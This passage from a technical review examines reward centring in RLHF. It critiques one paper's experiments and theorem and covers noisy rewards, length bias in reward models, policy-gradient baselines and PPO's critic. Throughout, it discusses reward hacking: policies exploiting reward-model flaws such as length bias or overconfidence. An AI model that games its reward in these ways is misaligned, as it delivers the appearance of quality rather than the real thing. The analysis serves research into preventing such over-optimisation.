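UltraRM and PairRM also rank the rival methods differently. Based on the new policy's win rates, PPO was its strongest rival on all three datasets with UltraRM as the judge and its weakest with PairRM. Both judges were trained on the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback, so their training data alone can't explain the difference. Shen and colleagues regard UltraFeedback's overlap with their own datasets as a reason to trust the judges, but the overlap also makes the judges more likely to share biases with the reward model used to train the policy.

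For the benchmark tests, the team started from Mistral-7B-Instruct instead of Llama. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, the average score was 6.90 out of 10 with the centred reward and 6.88 with ordinary PPO, not a meaningful difference. The difference was larger on RED-EVAL, which uses jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to answer harmful questions). The average success rate of these attacks was 0.116 with PPO and 0.043 with the centred reward. A policy can also lower this rate by refusing more requests of every kind, which RED-EVAL doesn't test for.

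Shen and colleagues also grouped prompts by the average score of the SFT model's responses and measured how much the reward rose during PPO. The centred reward tended to produce larger gains on the low-scoring prompts, which they interpret as better performance on difficult prompts. However, the gains are in the reward model's scores, and a prompt can score low because of an offset even if the SFT model answers it well. The finding also fits poorly with the claim that the centred reward gives difficult prompts less weight.

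None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the subtraction. The new policies were also trained with λ, and Shen and colleagues do not report a run that subtracts without rescaling. They also leave it unclear whether the PPO baseline still divided by the running standard deviation, a step they had found harmful. Some of the lead over PPO could therefore come from the scale of the rewards.

### One reference response or several

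A stored mean of k scores has a sampling error of s/√k, which is s for one response, 0.58 · s for three and 0.45 · s for five. PPO uses the same stored mean whenever the prompt comes up, so the error does not average out during training and acts as a new offset for that prompt. If the only reference response in the worked example had scored 5.0, A would have received a centred reward of −2.0 despite being better than the SFT model's usual response.

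Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with ordinary PPO for one, three and five reference responses. In the table, a lead is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses in the human-assisted evaluation.

| Result against PPO | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead on harmlessness | 15.7 | 11.7 | 17.7 |
| Lead on helpfulness | 2.9 | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| Lead on summaries, as printed | 3.0 | 15.0 | 28.0 |
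| UltraRM win rate, HH-RLHF | 49.2% | 52.4% | 54.4% |
| UltraRM win rate, summaries | 74.0% | 81.0% | 80.0% |
| UltraRM win rate, PKU | 51.4% | 51.4% | 51.8% |

More reference responses seem to help with helpfulness and summaries, but not consistently elsewhere. The summary leads for k = 1 and k = 3 are doubtful. If the percentages behind them follow the order that fits the other rows, they show more losses than wins, and the leads would be −3 and −15. But UltraRM clearly favoured the new policy in both cases, so the wins and losses may have been swapped.

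Fewer than five responses may give most of the benefit. UltraRM's average score was slightly higher with three responses than with five on all three datasets. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that one reference response worked about as well as ten when they passed the difference in scores through a sigmoid. This result does not directly apply to plain subtraction, because a sigmoid limits how much one unusual reference score can change the reward.

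### Later uses

A month after the Shen paper, *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) described the same subtraction in the training of ChatGLM, a chatbot service built on models from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. The reward model's scores differed widely between tasks such as creative writing, mathematics and role play. To remove these differences, Hou and colleagues generated one reference response per prompt and subtracted its score, without λ or any other normalisation of the rewards.

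Hou and colleagues compared PPO with and without the subtraction on a 32-billion-parameter model. The reward grew similarly in both runs, but with the subtraction it started near zero, and they report steadier training. They also write that the KL divergence from the SFT model rose much less without the subtraction. If so, the subtraction made the policy drift further for a similar gain in reward. But they call this result expected, which would make more sense if they had mixed up the two runs.

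Hou and colleagues did not compare the quality of the two policies' responses, but they did compare their PPO policy with the SFT model on 400 Chinese instructions. Human judges preferred PPO in 30% of cases and the SFT model in 15%, and the rest were ties. The average response also grew from 306 to 380 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although the team had balanced the reward model's training data for length. A smaller policy with 6 billion parameters wrote slightly shorter responses after PPO. The larger policy's longer responses could mean that the reward still favored length, which subtraction would not change, but some of the added text may have been useful.

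Some methods for reasoning tasks also sample from the reference policy before training. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses the samples to estimate a value for each prompt, which it subtracts from the reward, so that training needs only one new response per prompt at a time. This value is what the best policy could achieve after subtracting the KL penalty, so it is generally higher than the reference policy's mean score. *BASIS* (2026) stores the mean score of 32 or 64 responses per prompt and uses it to calculate baselines during training. The sampling took a few hours on the four-GPU machine used for training. Both methods compute rewards by checking answers rather than with a model of human preferences, so their results are evidence that the sampling step is practical, but not that it prevents reward hacking.

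### The missing test for over-optimisation

Shen and colleagues compared only finished policies, whereas Gao and colleagues used their gold model to track quality during training. For each method, Shen's team kept the version of the policy with the highest reward on validation prompts. If the raw reward was still rising after true quality had peaked, this rule would select a version from after the peak. A win over PPO could therefore mean that the new policy over-optimised less, or that it learned better from the same reward. The team also did not report response lengths, which might have revealed one common form of reward hacking.

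Fu and colleagues ran a more direct test, measuring both the raw reward and the policy's win rate against the SFT model ten times during one pass through the training data. Under ordinary PPO, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell. They compared eight remedies this way but did not include plain subtraction.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), which shares three authors with the Shen paper, comes closer. Its method, AdvPO, subtracts a reference response's reward and lowers rewards where the reward model is uncertain. The team compared final policies from AdvPO with those from ordinary PPO and from "PPO-ref", which uses a reference response but no uncertainty penalty. On Reddit summaries, AdvPO led PPO by 57 percentage points and PPO-ref by 16, which suggests that the reference response accounted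 for much of the improvement. On HH-RLHF the leads were 11 and 10 points, so there is little sign that the reference response helped there. The team notes that the reference summaries were good, while the quality of the HH-RLHF references varied. They did not compare PPO-ref with PPO directly, so the effect of the reference response can only be estimated roughly from how each policy did against AdvPO.

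The same team also ran a gold-model test with no KL penalty and with 30% of the reward model's training labels randomly reversed. The gold reward eventually fell under ordinary PPO but stayed high under AdvPO. The test did not include PPO-ref, so it can't separate the effect of the subtraction from that of the uncertainty penalty.

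## Which reward errors subtraction removes

The claim that subtraction protects training from a noisy reward model rests mainly on theory, because the experiments with centred rewards do not isolate the effect of subtraction. Shen and colleagues support this claim with their Theorem 3.1, which is about the average centred reward on a single prompt.

### The theorem and a counterexample

The theorem assumes that every response is either good or bad and that a perfect reward model would score it 1 or 0. The actual reward model also gives only these two scores, but it makes mistakes:

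- c₀ is the probability that a bad response scores 1.
- c₁ is the probability that a good response scores 0.

Both rates can differ between prompts. Write r for the score of the policy's response, r_ref for the score of a single reference response, and p for the probability that the policy's response is truly good. The last premise is conditional independence: given whether the policy's response is good, r and r_ref are independent. The theorem then states that

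average of (r − r_ref) = (1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(r ≠ r_ref) · (2p − 1).

Shen and colleagues attribute three of their claimed benefits to these factors. They expect the first to penalise uncertainty, the second to encourage improvement and the third to give difficult prompts less weight.

The formula fails even for a perfect reward model, where c₀ and c₁ are zero. Suppose the policy's response is good half the time and the reference response independently scores 1 with probability 0.2. The average difference in scores is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, but the formula gives 1 · 0.5 · 0 = 0.

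On a harder prompt, the formula can get the sign wrong. If the two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, the difference is again 0.3, but the formula gives 1 · 0.42 · (−0.2), or about −0.08. The last factor also does not reduce the weight of difficult prompts, because it is −0.8 when p is 0.1 and only 0.2 when p is 0.6.

The proof wrongly assumes that the two scores are equally likely to agree whether the policy's response is good or bad. In the first example, a good response scores 1, and the reference response matches it 20% of the time. A bad response scores 0, and the reference response matches it 80% of the time. The chance of agreement differs even though the scores are independent, so conditional independence does not justify the assumption. If the reward model carries any information about quality, the chances are equal only when the reference response scores 1 half the time. Even then,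 the formula requires c₀ = c₁, because the proof also swaps the two error rates in the terms for disagreement.

### The version that holds

Let q be the probability that the reference response is truly good, and suppose that the same error rates apply to both responses. The policy's response scores 1 if it is good and the reward model recognises this, or if it is bad and the reward model mistakes it for good:

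average of r = p(1 − c₁) + (1 − p)c₀ = c₀ + (1 − c₀ − c₁)p.

The same equation with q in place of p gives the average score of the reference response. Subtracting one from the other leaves

average of (r − r_ref) = (1 − c₀ − c₁)(p − q).

This result needs no independence assumption, because the average of a difference is always the difference of the averages. With c₀ = 0.2, c₁ = 0.1, p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the average scores are 0.69 and 0.48. The centred reward averages 0.21, which is the true difference, p − q = 0.3, multiplied by 1 − c₀ − c₁ = 0.7.

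Subtraction cancels the additive c₀, the average score of a bad response. In this respect, c₀ acts as a prompt-level offset. If c₀ is 0.4 for one prompt and 0 for another, a policy that writes only bad responses averages 0.4 on the first and 0 on the second. Subtracting the scores of equally bad reference responses brings both averages to 0.

The shrinking factor, by contrast, is already present in the raw reward. With the error rates above, a good response averages 0.9 and a bad one 0.2, a gap of 0.7. On a prompt where both error rates are 0.4, the gap is 0.2. The raw reward therefore separates good and bad responses less on unreliable prompts, even without subtraction. The claimed robustness doesn't require subtraction either if the error rates are the same everywhere, because the average raw reward then rises linearly with p and noise does not change which policy is best.

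Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same straight-line relation for noisy scores of 0 or 1. They call the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁ Youden's index, its name in statistics, and study its effect on GRPO. In their model, if the index is positive, training eventually reaches the same accuracy as with clean rewards, but at a different speed. A negative index makes the policy steadily worse. They tested this by corrupting the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model as it learned to write Python code, and its accuracy changed from rising to falling as the index crossed zero.

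### Support from learning with noisy labels

Shen and colleagues took inspiration from research on training classifiers with wrong labels, which also offers the best defence of their claim about noise. In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues assume that each label flips at random with a probability that depends only on the true class. They construct a corrected loss whose average over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the true ones. The correction requires the two flip rates, which they tune on held-out data when the rates are unknown.

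Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, apply the same correction to rewards. For scores of 0 and 1 it becomes

corrected reward = (r − c₀) / (1 − c₀ − c₁).

With c₀ = 0.2 and c₁ = 0.1, a score of 1 becomes 1.14 and a score of 0 becomes −0.29. Good responses then average 1 and bad ones average 0. On five Atari games, the correction raised PPO's average score by 84.6% when 10% of rewards were wrong and by 80.8% when 30% were. The correction also increases the reward's variance, which grows without limit as c₀ + c₁ approaches 1.

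If we apply this correction to both the policy's response and the reference response, the difference between the corrected rewards is (r − r_ref) / (1 − c₀ − c₁). The c₀ in the numerator cancels. If the error rates are the same for all prompts, the denominator only rescales the reward, so the centred reward, r − r_ref, is as good as the corrected one apart from its scale, and a developer can compute it without estimating the noise.

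Liu and Guo, who also co-wrote the Shen paper, use a similar subtraction to train classifiers in *Peer Loss Functions* (2019). They take the usual loss and subtract the loss between the classifier's prediction for one random example and the recorded label of another. The average of this difference on noisy labels is exactly 1 − c₀ − c₁ times what it would be on clean labels. On the Splice dataset, with equal-sized classes and 40% of the labels in each class flipped, the method reached 81.9% accuracy, against 62.6% for ordinary training.

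Subtraction matters more in that setting than in RLHF. Label noise adds a term to the classifier's loss that depends on the classifier's predictions. If positive labels flip more often than negative ones, for example, the term favours predicting "negative". The loss on the mismatched pair contains the same term, so subtracting that loss removes the distortion. In RLHF the corresponding term is c₀, which is the same for every policy that shares the prompt's error rates, so it would not change which of them is best even if it were left in.

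All three methods also assume that mistakes depend only on whether the answer is truly good or bad, not on its other features. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) points out this restriction in earlier work on noise-corrected losses, and Liu and Guo leave errors that vary from example to example to future research. Some assumption about the errors is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that every learning system can be misled if there is no limit on how rewards can be corrupted.

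### Noise in a deterministic reward model

A trained reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so c₀ has to be the share of the policy's bad responses to a prompt that the reward model accepts, rather than the chance of a random error. This share changes with the policy. Suppose a prompt has 100 equally likely bad responses and the reward model accepts 20 of them, so that c₀ = 0.2. Training makes those 20 more likely and the other 80 less likely. If only the 20 remain, c₀ is 1 and Youden's index is at most zero, even though no score has changed.

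Reward hacking breaks the assumption that the policy and the reference response share the same error rates. Suppose both are good 40% of the time, and 10% of good responses are scored as bad in both cases (c₁ = 0.1). If bad responses are scored as good 20% of the time for the reference (c₀ = 0.2), but training has raised that rate to 50% for the policy, the average scores are 0.48 for the reference and 0.66 for the policy. The centred reward is 0.18 even though the policy has not improved.

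Human labels contain randomness, but it enters earlier, when developers train the reward model. A new set of labels would produce a reward model with different mistakes. Because the policy trains against only one reward model, the same mistakes remain throughout training, and more training steps do not average them out.

Scores can still vary unpredictably across sampled responses, and subtracting the score of a single reference response may increase this variation. Suppose the errors in the two scores have the same variance v and correlation ρ. The error in their difference has variance 2v(1 − ρ), which is smaller than v only if ρ is above 0.5. If the errors are independent, subtraction doubles the variance. In the earlier example with average scores of 0.69 and 0.48, subtracting independent scores would raise the standard deviation of the reward from 0.46 to 0.68.

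Subtracting a reference response's reward removes only the error that the two responses share. If their errors are independent, nothing cancels, and the difference has variance 2v, where v is the error variance of each reward. Averaging over five reference responses would lower this to 1.2v. Shen and colleagues attribute their weak results on helpfulness and summaries with one reference response to this kind of sampling noise.

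### Offsets cancel and systematic errors stay

Real reward models give scores on a continuous scale, and their errors can be split in a way that does not rely on the two error rates. Write the raw reward as

r(x, y) = u(x, y) + c(x) + e(x, y),

where u is the response's true quality, c(x) the prompt-level offset and e the systematic error. Subtracting the score of a reference response y_ref gives

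centred reward = [u(x, y) − u(x, y_ref)] + [e(x, y) − e(x, y_ref)].

The offset is gone whatever its size. The systematic error cancels only where the two responses have it in equal measure.

Suppose the reward model adds 0.01 points per word regardless of content. A 400-word response receives a bonus of 4.0 points, and a 150-word reference response receives 1.5. If the two are equally good, the centred reward should be zero, but it is 2.5. The subtraction removes the same 1.5 points from every response to the prompt, so an equally good 500-word response gets 3.5, and each extra word still adds 0.01. To cancel the bonus, the developer would need a reference response of the same length for each policy response, but the usual procedure stores one average score per prompt.

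### Length bias in current reward models

Length bias still matters because better training data has not eliminated it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a current benchmark. For each of a set of school maths problems, they compared an incorrect answer with two correct ones, a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often in both versions.

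All five models failed the test. The oldest scored padded answers higher, while several newer ones penalised padding so strongly that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the bias towards length and appear to have overcorrected. In the example above, this overcorrection would turn the bonus into a penalty of 0.01 per word, and subtraction would leave −2.5 points instead of 2.5.

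The models also made systematic errors that did not involve length. When a correct answer began by expressing doubt, their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model could otherwise judge correctly, the model preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

To reduce length bias, Fein and colleagues take the average difference between the network's internal vectors for padded and concise answers, and remove that direction before the last layer computes the score. On open-ended requests, the correlation between reward and length among 64 responses to the same prompt fell from an average strength of 0.10 to 0.04. Subtracting a reference response's score could not have changed this figure, because it shifts all 64 rewards equally. Their method could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with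 right ones or causing other harm.

A correlation calculated over many prompts at once can hide length bias among responses to the same prompt. The companion paper *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-tested an earlier correction that estimates the overall relation between length and reward and subtracts it. The overall correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, all four newer reward models then gave higher rewards to shorter ones, and three had a stronger length bias than before. Centred rewards could give a similar false impression. If prompts that call for long answers also have high offsets, subtracting the offsets lowers the overall correlation but doesn't change the reward for padding any given answer.

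The most direct remedy is to penalise length, but this can create new problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and subtracted up to 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. They conclude that the penalty shifted the policy from exploiting one flaw in the reward to exploiting another. However, this reward model already penalised long answers in the maths test, so some of the damage may have come from adding to that bias. A penalty fitted to a measured preference for length might do less harm.

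## Whether subtraction changes what the policy learns

Subtracting a reference response's score removes prompt-level offsets, but this helps only if the offsets were harming training. In the standard theory of policy gradients, an offset that is the same for every response to a prompt changes neither the expected update nor the best policy. If that theory described PPO exactly, the gains Shen and colleagues reported would have to come from steadier updates or from something other than the subtraction.

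### Two reasons why the offset cancels

Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, move the policy's parameters in the direction

average of r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the policy's probability for response y and ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes y more likely. A number b(x) subtracted from every reward is called a baseline. It changes the direction by −b(x) times the average of ∇log π(y|x), and that average is zero:

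Σ π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so no update can make every response more likely at once. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) uses this argument for baselines that depend only on the prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) points out that the baseline may also be random, provided it is independent of the policy's sampled response given the prompt. Stored scores of SFT responses meet this condition.

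Suppose the policy in the worked example writes the reference response with probability 0.5, the good response A with 0.3 and the padded response B with 0.2. The average raw reward is then 3.1. If the policy has one adjustable number per response and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, the gradient for each number is the response's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That gives −0.55 for the reference response, −0.03 for A and +0.58 for B. Subtracting the reference response's reward of 2.0 lowers all three rewards and their average equally, so the gradients stay the same.

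The other derivation concerns the end point of training and uses the formula behind DPO, in which the best policy's probability for a response is proportional to the reference policy's probability times e^(r/β). Subtracting b(x) from r multiplies this product by e^(−b(x)/β) for every response, a shared factor that cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, raw rewards of 2, 3 and 6 and centred rewards of 0, 1 and 4 both lead to a policy that writes B 94% of the time.

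Both derivations assume plain subtraction. A cap on the difference would invalidate them, because the effect of b(x) would then depend on the response's score.

### Group means as reference scores

Some algorithms already subtract something very like a reference score. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method from 1992, multiplies a response's reward by ∇log π(y|x). *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) applied a variant called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) to RLHF. RLOO samples k responses to a prompt and replaces each response's reward with that reward minus the mean reward of the other k − 1. The other responses act as references, drawn from the current policy instead of the SFT model.

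Suppose the policy generates four responses with raw rewards of 1, 3, 4 and 8, and the stored mean reward of the SFT responses is 2. The table shows the weight each algorithm puts on each response.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Centred reward | −1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| RLOO weight, from raw rewards | −4.00 | −1.33 | 0 | 5.33 |
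| RLOO weight, from centred rewards | −4.00 | −1.33 | 0 | 5.33 |
| GRPO weight, from raw rewards | −1.18 | −0.39 | 0 | 1.57 |
| GRPO weight, from centred rewards | −1.18 | −0.39 | 0 | 1.57 |

Here the updates are identical in every batch, not only on average, so centring the rewards before GRPO or RLOO has no effect. GRPO's group mean includes the response's own reward and is therefore not independent of it, but this only shrinks every difference by the same factor, (k − 1)/k, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

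The choice of reference affects how much the updates vary. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that, under suitable conditions, the baseline that minimises the gradient's variance is the current policy's expected reward on the prompt. A stored SFT mean estimates this well at the start of training, but once the policy's expected reward has risen by 2 points, the stored mean is 2 points too low. A group mean reflects the current policy but requires several new responses per prompt at each step, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) adds that a mean over a small group is itself a noisy estimate. Using a single reference response from the current policy takes less compute. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a method that uses the reward of the policy's greedy response, formed by always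 taking the most probable next token.

Ahmadian and colleagues report that RLOO's baseline was much more effective than a running average of rewards across all prompts, which leaves prompt-level offsets in place. Removing these offsets may therefore help an algorithm without a critic, although RLOO also trained on more responses per prompt. RLOO beat PPO on every dataset and model they tested.

### What the critic has to learn

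PPO gets its baseline from the critic, which can be wrong. If an offset raises every score on a prompt by 10 points and the critic's prediction also rises by 10, the policy update stays the same. Until the critic has learned the offset, PPO treats the extra 10 points as if the response had been better than expected.

Two settings determine how this error spreads over a response. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The the other setting, λ, is part of PPO's usual method of estimating advantages, meaning how much better than expected a choice turned out. This λ is not the rescaling factor of Shen and colleagues. If d = γλ and the critic has not yet adapted, an offset c changes a token's advantage by roughly c · d^n, where n is the number of tokens still to come. With d = 0.95 and c = 10, the advantage rises by about 3.6 for a token 20 places before the end and by about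 0.06 for a token 100 places before it.

The error would cancel on average if every possible next token gained the same amount, but tokens that bring the end of the response closer gain more. A positive offset therefore favours short responses, and a negative one favours long responses, until the critic learns to predict the offset. With d = 1 this bias disappears, because every token gains the full 10 points. In a test with a Llama 7B model on HH-RLHF, Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ between 0 and 1 and found that PPO reached the highest reward at 1. With λ = 1 and no discounting, centring does little for PPO beyond lowering variance.

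Shen and colleagues list λ as 1 and the discount factor γ as 0.95, but RLHF usually uses a γ of 1, so they may have swapped the two values. If they did use a γ of 0.95, a reward 20 tokens away counts for 36% of its value and one 40 tokens away for 13%. Positive raw rewards would then favour ending the response early, even with a perfect critic, and subtraction would change the objective itself.

Clipping can also let the critic's errors affect what the policy learns. Suppose a response is 1 point worse than the policy's average, and the critic's prediction for that prompt is 10 points too low. PPO computes an advantage of +9 and makes the response more likely, up to the clipping limit of about 20%, when it should make it less likely. Without clipping, the effects of such errors cancel out over many samples. Clipping limits some updates and not others, so the effects may not cancel completely.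 What remains is probably small, because Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average and that turning it off made no meaningful difference to learning.

Centring can also make the critic's task harder at first. Shen and colleagues initialised the critic from the reward model. If they kept the reward model's output layer, the critic's first predictions were probably close to the raw scores, including their offsets. Subtracting the reference scores would then have made those predictions wrong until the critic unlearned the offsets.

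### An algorithm that uses only differences

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calls an algorithm invariant if adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves its updates unchanged, given the same prompts and responses. The paper proves that PPO is not invariant when the critic starts from the same parameters with and without the offset, because the offset enters the advantages as described above. DPO is invariant, and so is P3O, the algorithm the paper proposes.

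P3O samples two responses to each prompt and has no critic. Its derivation starts from the ordinary policy gradient with the policy's expected reward as the baseline, then uses the second response to estimate that expectation. Averaging over the two possible orders gives the update

½ · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] · ∇log [π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x)].

If the two responses are A and B from the worked example, the difference is −3, and the update makes B more likely relative to A. Adding the same offset to both scores changes neither the difference nor the update. On fresh responses, the update formula is the same as RLOO's with k = 2. P3O adds probability ratios so that one batch can be used for several updates, and it also adds a form of clipping.

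The theorem compares single updates and does not establish how large the difference is in practice or whether it lasts once the critic has adapted. Wu and colleagues tested P3O as a whole on Reddit summaries and HH-RLHF, with policies of 1 and 6 billion parameters. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, P3O reached a higher reward than PPO and than a version of DPO that labels new responses with the reward model. The policies had trained on this same reward, so it can't reveal reward hacking.

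In a more independent evaluation on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 chose P3O's responses over PPO's 57.0% of the time and over the SFT model's 69.3% of the time. However, P3O had moved further from the SFT model, with a KL divergence of 9.8 against PPO's 7.0, because the team had chosen the version of each policy with the highest reward. P3O's responses averaged 80 tokens against 109, so a bias toward longer responses does not explain the result.

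The DPO policy illustrates why KL divergence matters. Its divergence was 12.0, and its average reward was almost exactly the same as P3O's. It won 49.5% of its comparisons with P3O under the reward model, but only 45.4% under GPT-4.

The PPO baseline was reasonable. Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for PPO, reused it for the other algorithms, and doubled PPO's batch size so that all of them used the same number of responses. But besides its invariance, P3O also differs from PPO by dropping the critic and treating the response as a single choice instead of a series of tokens. No run added artificial offsets to the reward, which would have measured how much they hurt PPO's performance.

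### When the baseline still matters

The proof that a baseline cancels is about averages, and a training run sees a limited number of random samples. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, therefore derive the baseline that reduces the random variation most. Write g for the length of the vector ∇log π(y|x). Minimising the average of g² · (r − b)² over b gives

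b = average of (g² · r) / average of g².

This baseline is a mean of the rewards that gives more weight to responses with larger gradients. Computing g for every response takes a lot of computation, so Hao and colleagues assume that g² grows in proportion to the number of tokens, which makes the baseline a length-weighted mean. If a correct answer of 100 tokens scores 1 and a wrong one of 300 tokens scores 0, the baseline is 0.25, where GRPO would use 0.5. A constant added to every reward still cancels when the baseline is subtracted, because the weights add up to 1.

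The measured benefit is small. Hao and colleagues compared the method with GRPO on competition mathematics, with rewards from an answer checker. Accuracy on a single attempt was 95.3% for the new method against 95.1% for GRPO on MATH-500, 68.5% against 68.0% on AIME 2024, and 50.0% against 50.2% on AIME 2025. The new method also kept the policy closer to its starting point. Unlike the new method, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even these differences may not be due to the baseline.

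A cruder experiment supports the theory more directly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced GRPO's group mean with a constant. With a constant of 0, training only reinforces correct answers, and with a constant of 1, it only discourages wrong ones. Both versions reached about the same single-attempt accuracy as ordinary GRPO. The policy trained only on fresh responses, as the proof requires.

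Random variation can still change where training ends up. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that two baselines with equal gradient variance can produce different learning curves. With a low baseline, almost every sampled response looks better than expected, so the policy quickly concentrates on whatever responses it happens to sample. A higher baseline keeps its responses varied for longer. In one constructed problem with three possible actions, training with the minimum-variance baseline could settle on a worse action, while training with another, higher-variance baseline always reached the best one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise attributes the benefit of a baseline to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance. Both results concern natural policy gradients, an algorithm that rescales its updates, in problems far simpler than language,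 and in RLHF the KL penalty also discourages the policy from narrowing early. Still, the results show how a large positive offset could do lasting damage before the critic adapts.

The proof fails when the responses come from an older version of the policy. The average of ∇log π(y|x) over old responses is generally not zero, so a constant positive reward trains the policy to imitate them and a constant negative reward pushes it away from them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that pushing the policy away can eventually wreck it, and that a baseline helps by reducing the influence of responses with negative rewards. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) calculates the weights for rewards of 0 or 1. If a quarter of the responses in a group succeed, subtracting the group mean gives each success a weight of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Raising the baseline by 0.1 changes these to 0.65 and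 −0.35, and the weights no longer sum to zero over the group.

For old data, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove that the baseline is no longer a free choice. Training can correct each response's weight by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old policies, but for long responses these ratios vary enormously. Without the correction, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective stays put only if the baseline there equals

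β · log [average of e^(r/β) under the reference policy].

In the worked example, with β = 1 and equal probabilities, this is 4.97, while the mean score is 3.67. A fixed SFT mean would therefore be too low and would keep pulling the policy towards its old responses. Cao and colleagues found that such a shift can help when data are limited, because it makes training more conservative on responses that the data cover poorly. PPO lies between the two cases because it reuses each batch for several updates but corrects for the change in the policy.

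### The rescaling factor changes the optimum

Shen and colleagues also multiplied the centred reward by their factor λ, and this step does not cancel. With b for the subtracted score, the objective becomes

λ · (r − b) − β · KL = λ · [(r − b) − (β/λ) · KL].

Multiplying the reward by λ, the factor in front of the bracket, has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the KL coefficient by λ. In the worked example with β = 1, setting λ to 2 squares the factor by which the best policy raises the odds of B against A, from about 20 to about 400, with or without centring.

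Shen and colleagues fixed β at 0.05. In the earlier example, λ fell from 21 to 2 as the policy's gain grew, so the effective coefficient, β/λ, would rise from 0.0024 to 0.025. The penalty would then be almost absent early in training and grow stronger as the policy improves.

As a correction to the learning rate, λ does little. Shen and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the overall scale of the objective has little lasting effect on the step size. The main effect of λ is probably to weaken the KL penalty. (GRPO would cancel a constant positive λ, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which λ also multiplies.)

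If the ordinary PPO runs still divided rewards by their running standard deviation, the gap between the effective KL coefficients is even wider. A standard deviation of 2, for example, would have the same effect as doubling β to 0.1, which is four times the effective coefficient of the centred run at λ = 2. The weaker penalty would have let the centred policy move much further from the SFT model, which could produce better responses in a short run and more reward hacking in a long one. Shen and colleagues do not report the KL divergence of either policy, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of centring from that of a weaker penalty.

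### Two conflicting results

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a nonlinear transform of the centred reward and tested each ingredient separately. They found that centring alone did not change the performance of RLHF compared with the raw reward. They explain that the subtracted term cancels in the formula for the KL-regularised optimum.

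| | Wang and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | PaLM 2 XXS | Llama 7B |
| Reward model | T5-base, 220 million parameters | Llama 7B |
| Score subtracted | Estimated 85th percentile of SFT scores | Mean of five SFT scores |
| Rescaling by λ | No | Yes |
| KL coefficient β | Several values | 0.05 |
| Critic's learning rate relative to the policy's | 8 times | 3 times |
| Reported result | No change on helpfulness | Clear gains over PPO on most tasks |

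The subtracted percentile in the Wang experiment comes from two small models that predict the mean and spread of the SFT scores for each prompt. The percentile is higher than the mean, but both depend only on the prompt, so in theory subtracting either has the same effect. The rescaling is a more likely reason for the disagreement. Wang and colleagues trained policies at several KL coefficients for each kind of reward, and with their nonlinear transform they needed smaller coefficients to reach the same KL divergence. A comparison at equal β can therefore be unfair even when nobody deliberately rescaled the reward.

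The critic may also have contributed to this result. Wang and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, which they found sufficient for convergence, and their critic learned quickly relative to the policy, so it had ample time to absorb any offsets. Centring could therefore have given a temporary benefit that vanished by the end of training. The result also covers only one task and a small reward model, so it can't rule out a benefit where offsets are larger, as they were across the varied tasks of ChatGLM.

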